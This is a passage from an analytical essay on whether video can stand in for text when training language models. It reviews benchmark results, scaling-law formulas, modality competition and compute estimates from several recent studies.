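| Average of 4 video tests | – | 49.7% | 52.6% |
| Average of 10 image tests | – | 48.7% | 53.8% |
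| Average of 14 text tests | 51.4% | 48.0% | 48.9% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.4% | 49.9% | 54.8% |
| Mixed reasoning problems (BBH) | 38.9% | 23.9% | 29.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 62.4% | 61.2% | 60.8% |

Training on video clearly improved performance on images and other video. On text, the copy trained on video did slightly better than the copy that wasn't, but both did worse than the original model. Training on images had damaged their reasoning, and training on video first may have reduced this damage by adapting the model to pictures.

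Even that small advantage on text may be due to chance. Gains on two reasoning tests, GSM8K and BBH, account for 86% of it. When Hwang and colleagues repeated the image training from the same starting point, the BBH score alone changed by 11.7 points. That shifts the 14-test average by 0.84 points, about as much as the whole advantage of 0.86. The experiment gives good evidence that raw video does little harm to text ability, but no good evidence that it helps.

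Nearly all of the gains on images and video also came early, in the first 30% of training, which used about 47,000 hours of video. Another 108,000 hours changed the averages by less than half a point. If larger models behaved the same way, a developer would need only about 0.002% of YouTube to get this benefit. But a larger model trained on more closely spaced frames might learn more from additional video.

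The researchers didn't test whether frame order mattered. The biggest improvement, 8.2 points, was on questions about charts, and reading a chart doesn't require knowledge of movement. The model may simply have benefited from seeing more pictures, in which case still images would have worked equally well. Training another copy on shuffled frames would help settle this.

Hwang and colleagues also compared raw video with captions that another model wrote for the frames. When the model learned to predict a caption of the next frame instead of the next patch, its video and image scores were almost the same, but its text average was 1.5 points lower. Captions of the current frame did not improve the image scores. Part of the difference in text could again be chance, but the captions did not improve language enough to justify the extra work of generating them.

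### Video and text together from the start

When training starts from an existing language model, which already contains a lot of knowledge about the world, it is hard to tell what the model learned from video. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Beyond Language Modeling* by training models with 1.5 billion active parameters from scratch. One was trained on 520 billion tokens of text alone, and the others were trained on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of other material.

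They measured language ability by perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, so lower is better. The model trained with raw video did slightly better than the text-only model on web text like that in the training set, but slightly worse on a separate collection of notes. The model trained with captioned images had the highest perplexity on both.

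This is encouraging for a developer who wants one model to handle text and video, but it does not show that video can replace text. The combined models trained on twice as many tokens, and the fair comparison would be with a model that saw another 520 billion tokens of new text. Cuervo and Marxer quote the constants that Muennighoff and colleagues found for text, which give an estimate of how much that would have helped:

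prediction error = 1.87 + 521 / N^0.35 + 1,488 / D^0.35

Doubling D from 520 billion to 1,040 billion lowers the last term from 0.118 to 0.093, which reduces perplexity by about 2.5%. These models were small and already had plenty of text, so more would have made little difference. We can't learn much from an experiment under those conditions about how well video substitutes for text.

A second experiment used much less text and is more informative. Tong and colleagues trained models on every combination of text and multimodal data, using 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 billion tokens of each. By the formula above, going from 25 billion to 100 billion tokens of text should lower perplexity by about 12%. Adding multimodal data instead had very little effect on text performance, though adding text consistently improved image generation.

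In these experiments, picture tokens did almost nothing to improve text prediction. The results don't support counting a second of video as 22 or 30 text tokens, as Epoch AI's estimates do. However, the models processed text and pictures partly in separate layers, which protects the text from interference but may also have limited what the models could learn about text from the pictures. Larger models, or models that share more of their parameters between text and pictures, might transfer more.

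### When the two kinds of data compete

Aghajanyan and colleagues gave this subject its vocabulary in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023). Two kinds of data, or modalities, compete if a model trained on both does worse than two separate models that each see one of them, with the same number of tokens of each kind. If the combined model does better, there is synergy. In outline, their formula is

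combined error = average of the separate errors − C + A / N^α + B / D^β

C is the benefit of combining the two, and the last two terms are the harm from competition. That harm shrinks as the model and its data grow, while C stays fixed, so combining any pair with a positive C will eventually help. Aghajanyan and colleagues call the point where the benefit and harm are equal the competition barrier, and they estimated it for several pairs, including speech and text.

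*Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the formula guarantees such a barrier because it treats the benefit as a constant. The formula also uses the average error of the two modalities. If text helped a model with pictures but pictures didn't help it with text, the average would improve and the formula would show synergy, even though a developer short of text would have gained nothing.

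*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) proposes a law with one coefficient for how much text helps a model learn images and another for how much images help it learn text, along with penalties for repeating data. The one-sided results of Tong and colleagues suggest that separate coefficients are needed.

Tong and colleagues traced most of the competition they saw to two causes other than video. The first was captions, which are written differently from ordinary web text, so adding many of them changes the kind of writing a model learns to predict. Captions written by another model differed more from web text than captions people had put online did, and they harmed text performance more. This is a drawback of the cheaper method of describing frames in writing, which would add trillions of tokens in the style of model-written captions.

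The second cause was the design of the model. Giving text and pictures some layers of their own, instead of having them share every layer, lowered text perplexity from 15.9 to 15.1. With a sparse design, it fell to 12.5, though that model also had many more parameters in total. In the largest tests, at 10^21 FLOP, the perplexity of models trained on both kinds of data was within about 3% of that of text-only models. The combined model was slightly better with the ordinary design (13.3 against 13.6) and slightly worse with the sparse one (12.3 against 12.0).

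Another design choice, whether to use a separately trained image encoder, seems to matter less. Many developers attach one to a language model, which is called late fusion, while early fusion feeds images in without one. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models for *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* and found no inherent advantage for late fusion. Early fusion was stronger in smaller models and took less compute to train. These results concern images with text, and they don't show whether training on images reduces the amount of text a model needs.

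According to *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, several studies changed the share of images that came with matching text by adding unpaired text. This also increased the total amount of data, so researchers could not tell how much the pairing contributed. This gap matters for video because Emu3.5 relies on such pairing, with each phrase placed next to the frames it accompanied.

### How much video a large model could absorb

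Tong and colleagues also found that the best balance between model size and data differs for text and pictures. For text, the ideal amount of data grew with compute to the power of 0.53, close to the Chinchilla result. For pictures, the power was 0.63, so as models are scaled up, more of the added compute should go to extra pictures and less to extra parameters than for text.

This difference has a large effect in bigger models. If a model with 1 billion parameters needed 20 tokens per parameter for both text and pictures, a model with 100 billion would need 3.6 trillion tokens of text but 51 trillion of pictures, 14 times as many. A model with a trillion parameters would need 51 times as many picture tokens as text tokens. The starting value of 20 for pictures is only an illustration, but the ratios of 14 and 51 follow from the measured powers.

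On the same assumption, the right size of model for YouTube's 2,600 trillion tokens, at 300 a second, is far smaller than the 130 trillion parameters that the Chinchilla rule gave. With the steeper growth for pictures, the figures are

parameters = 1 billion × (2,600 trillion / 20 billion)^(0.37/0.63) = 1 trillion

compute = 6 × 1 trillion × 2,600 trillion = 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP

That is well within what Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. The result extrapolates a trend by a factor of ten million from models trained with at most about 10^21 FLOP. Tong and colleagues also measured the trend on still images, which lack the repetition between neighbouring video frames. Even so, the result suggests that large models could use a great deal of video, at least for learning to predict pictures.

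### What pictures teach that text does not

Some models learn from video without any language. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) is trained on videos with some regions hidden and learns to predict a numerical description of what is missing. It does not have to reproduce every pixel, so it can ignore details such as the exact pattern of leaves on a tree. Hwang and colleagues describe models of this type as a good basis for physical planning, such as working out which movements will produce a desired scene. These models usually have no language until researchers add it, so they show that video contains a lot to learn, but not that it can replace text.

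Tong and colleagues tested a similar ability, navigation, in their combined models. The model takes four frames from a robot's camera and a movement written as text, and predicts the camera's next frame. To plan a route, it predicts the results of 120 possible series of movements and selects the one whose final frame is closest to a picture of the goal.

One experiment started with 50 billion tokens of robot recordings and compared several ways of adding another 50 billion. Adding more robot recordings improved planning moderately. Adding ordinary video improved it more than adding robot recordings, captioned images or text, even though the video contained no robot movements. In another test, with 200 billion tokens in total, the model did about as well when navigation recordings made up 1% of the data as when they made up a much larger share. The model seems to have learned from general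 video most of what it needed about how scenes change with movement.

The pattern was similar for questions about images. A model trained on 20 billion tokens of such questions and 80 billion tokens of unlabelled video did better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of questions. Text and captioned images also helped when used in place of the video, so the gain came partly from variety and was not specific to video.

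### The redundancy argument

Sceptics often argue that video mostly repeats information already available in text. A recipe and a cooking video describe the same dish, and people have written down most of the facts they find worth knowing. If so, adding up the tokens of text and video counts the same information twice. Language models learn to handle pictures easily, which seems to support this argument. Qwen3-1.7B needed only 3.2 billion tokens of images with questions to learn the basics, and extra video soon stopped helping. The model had presumably already learned from text what dogs and kitchens are, and mainly had to learn what they look like.

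The usual reply is that transcripts leave out most of what a model could learn from video, not only the equations on a lecturer's board. Few people write down how cloth creases or how a room changes as someone walks across it, because readers already know. The navigation results support this reply, since the models learned more about movement from ordinary video than from the same amount of text. Emu3.5's data also supports it, since the transcripts hold about 1% as many tokens as the frames, though many of the frame tokens describe nearly unchanged scenes.

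Both sides are partly right, but neither argument explains why multimodal data barely changed how well a model with only 25 billion tokens of text predicted text. If video repeated the facts in text in a form that models could use, the model could have learned the facts it was missing from pictures. Its text scores should also have risen if video held a lot of new knowledge that carried over into language. More likely, models of this size learn little from pictures that they can express in words, however much video and text overlap.

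Text tests may also miss some of what video teaches. Most cover facts and problems that people have written down, so a model that had learned how objects fall or fit together would gain few points for it. But the 14 text tests that Hwang and colleagues used included PIQA, which tests everyday physical common sense, and scores on it were 72.3% without video and 72.2% with it.

None of these experiments separates the value of the transcripts from that of the pictures. BAAI always used the two together, while Hwang et al. and Tong et al. used video without its speech. A direct test would train several models with equal compute on the same limited text, repeated as needed, and add transcripts for one, frames for another and both for a third. A fourth model, given new text instead, would show how many tokens of text each hour of video had replaced. The models would need to be large. The controlled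 tests of video so far used models with fewer than 2 billion active parameters, and models that small may not show what larger ones can transfer from pictures to language.
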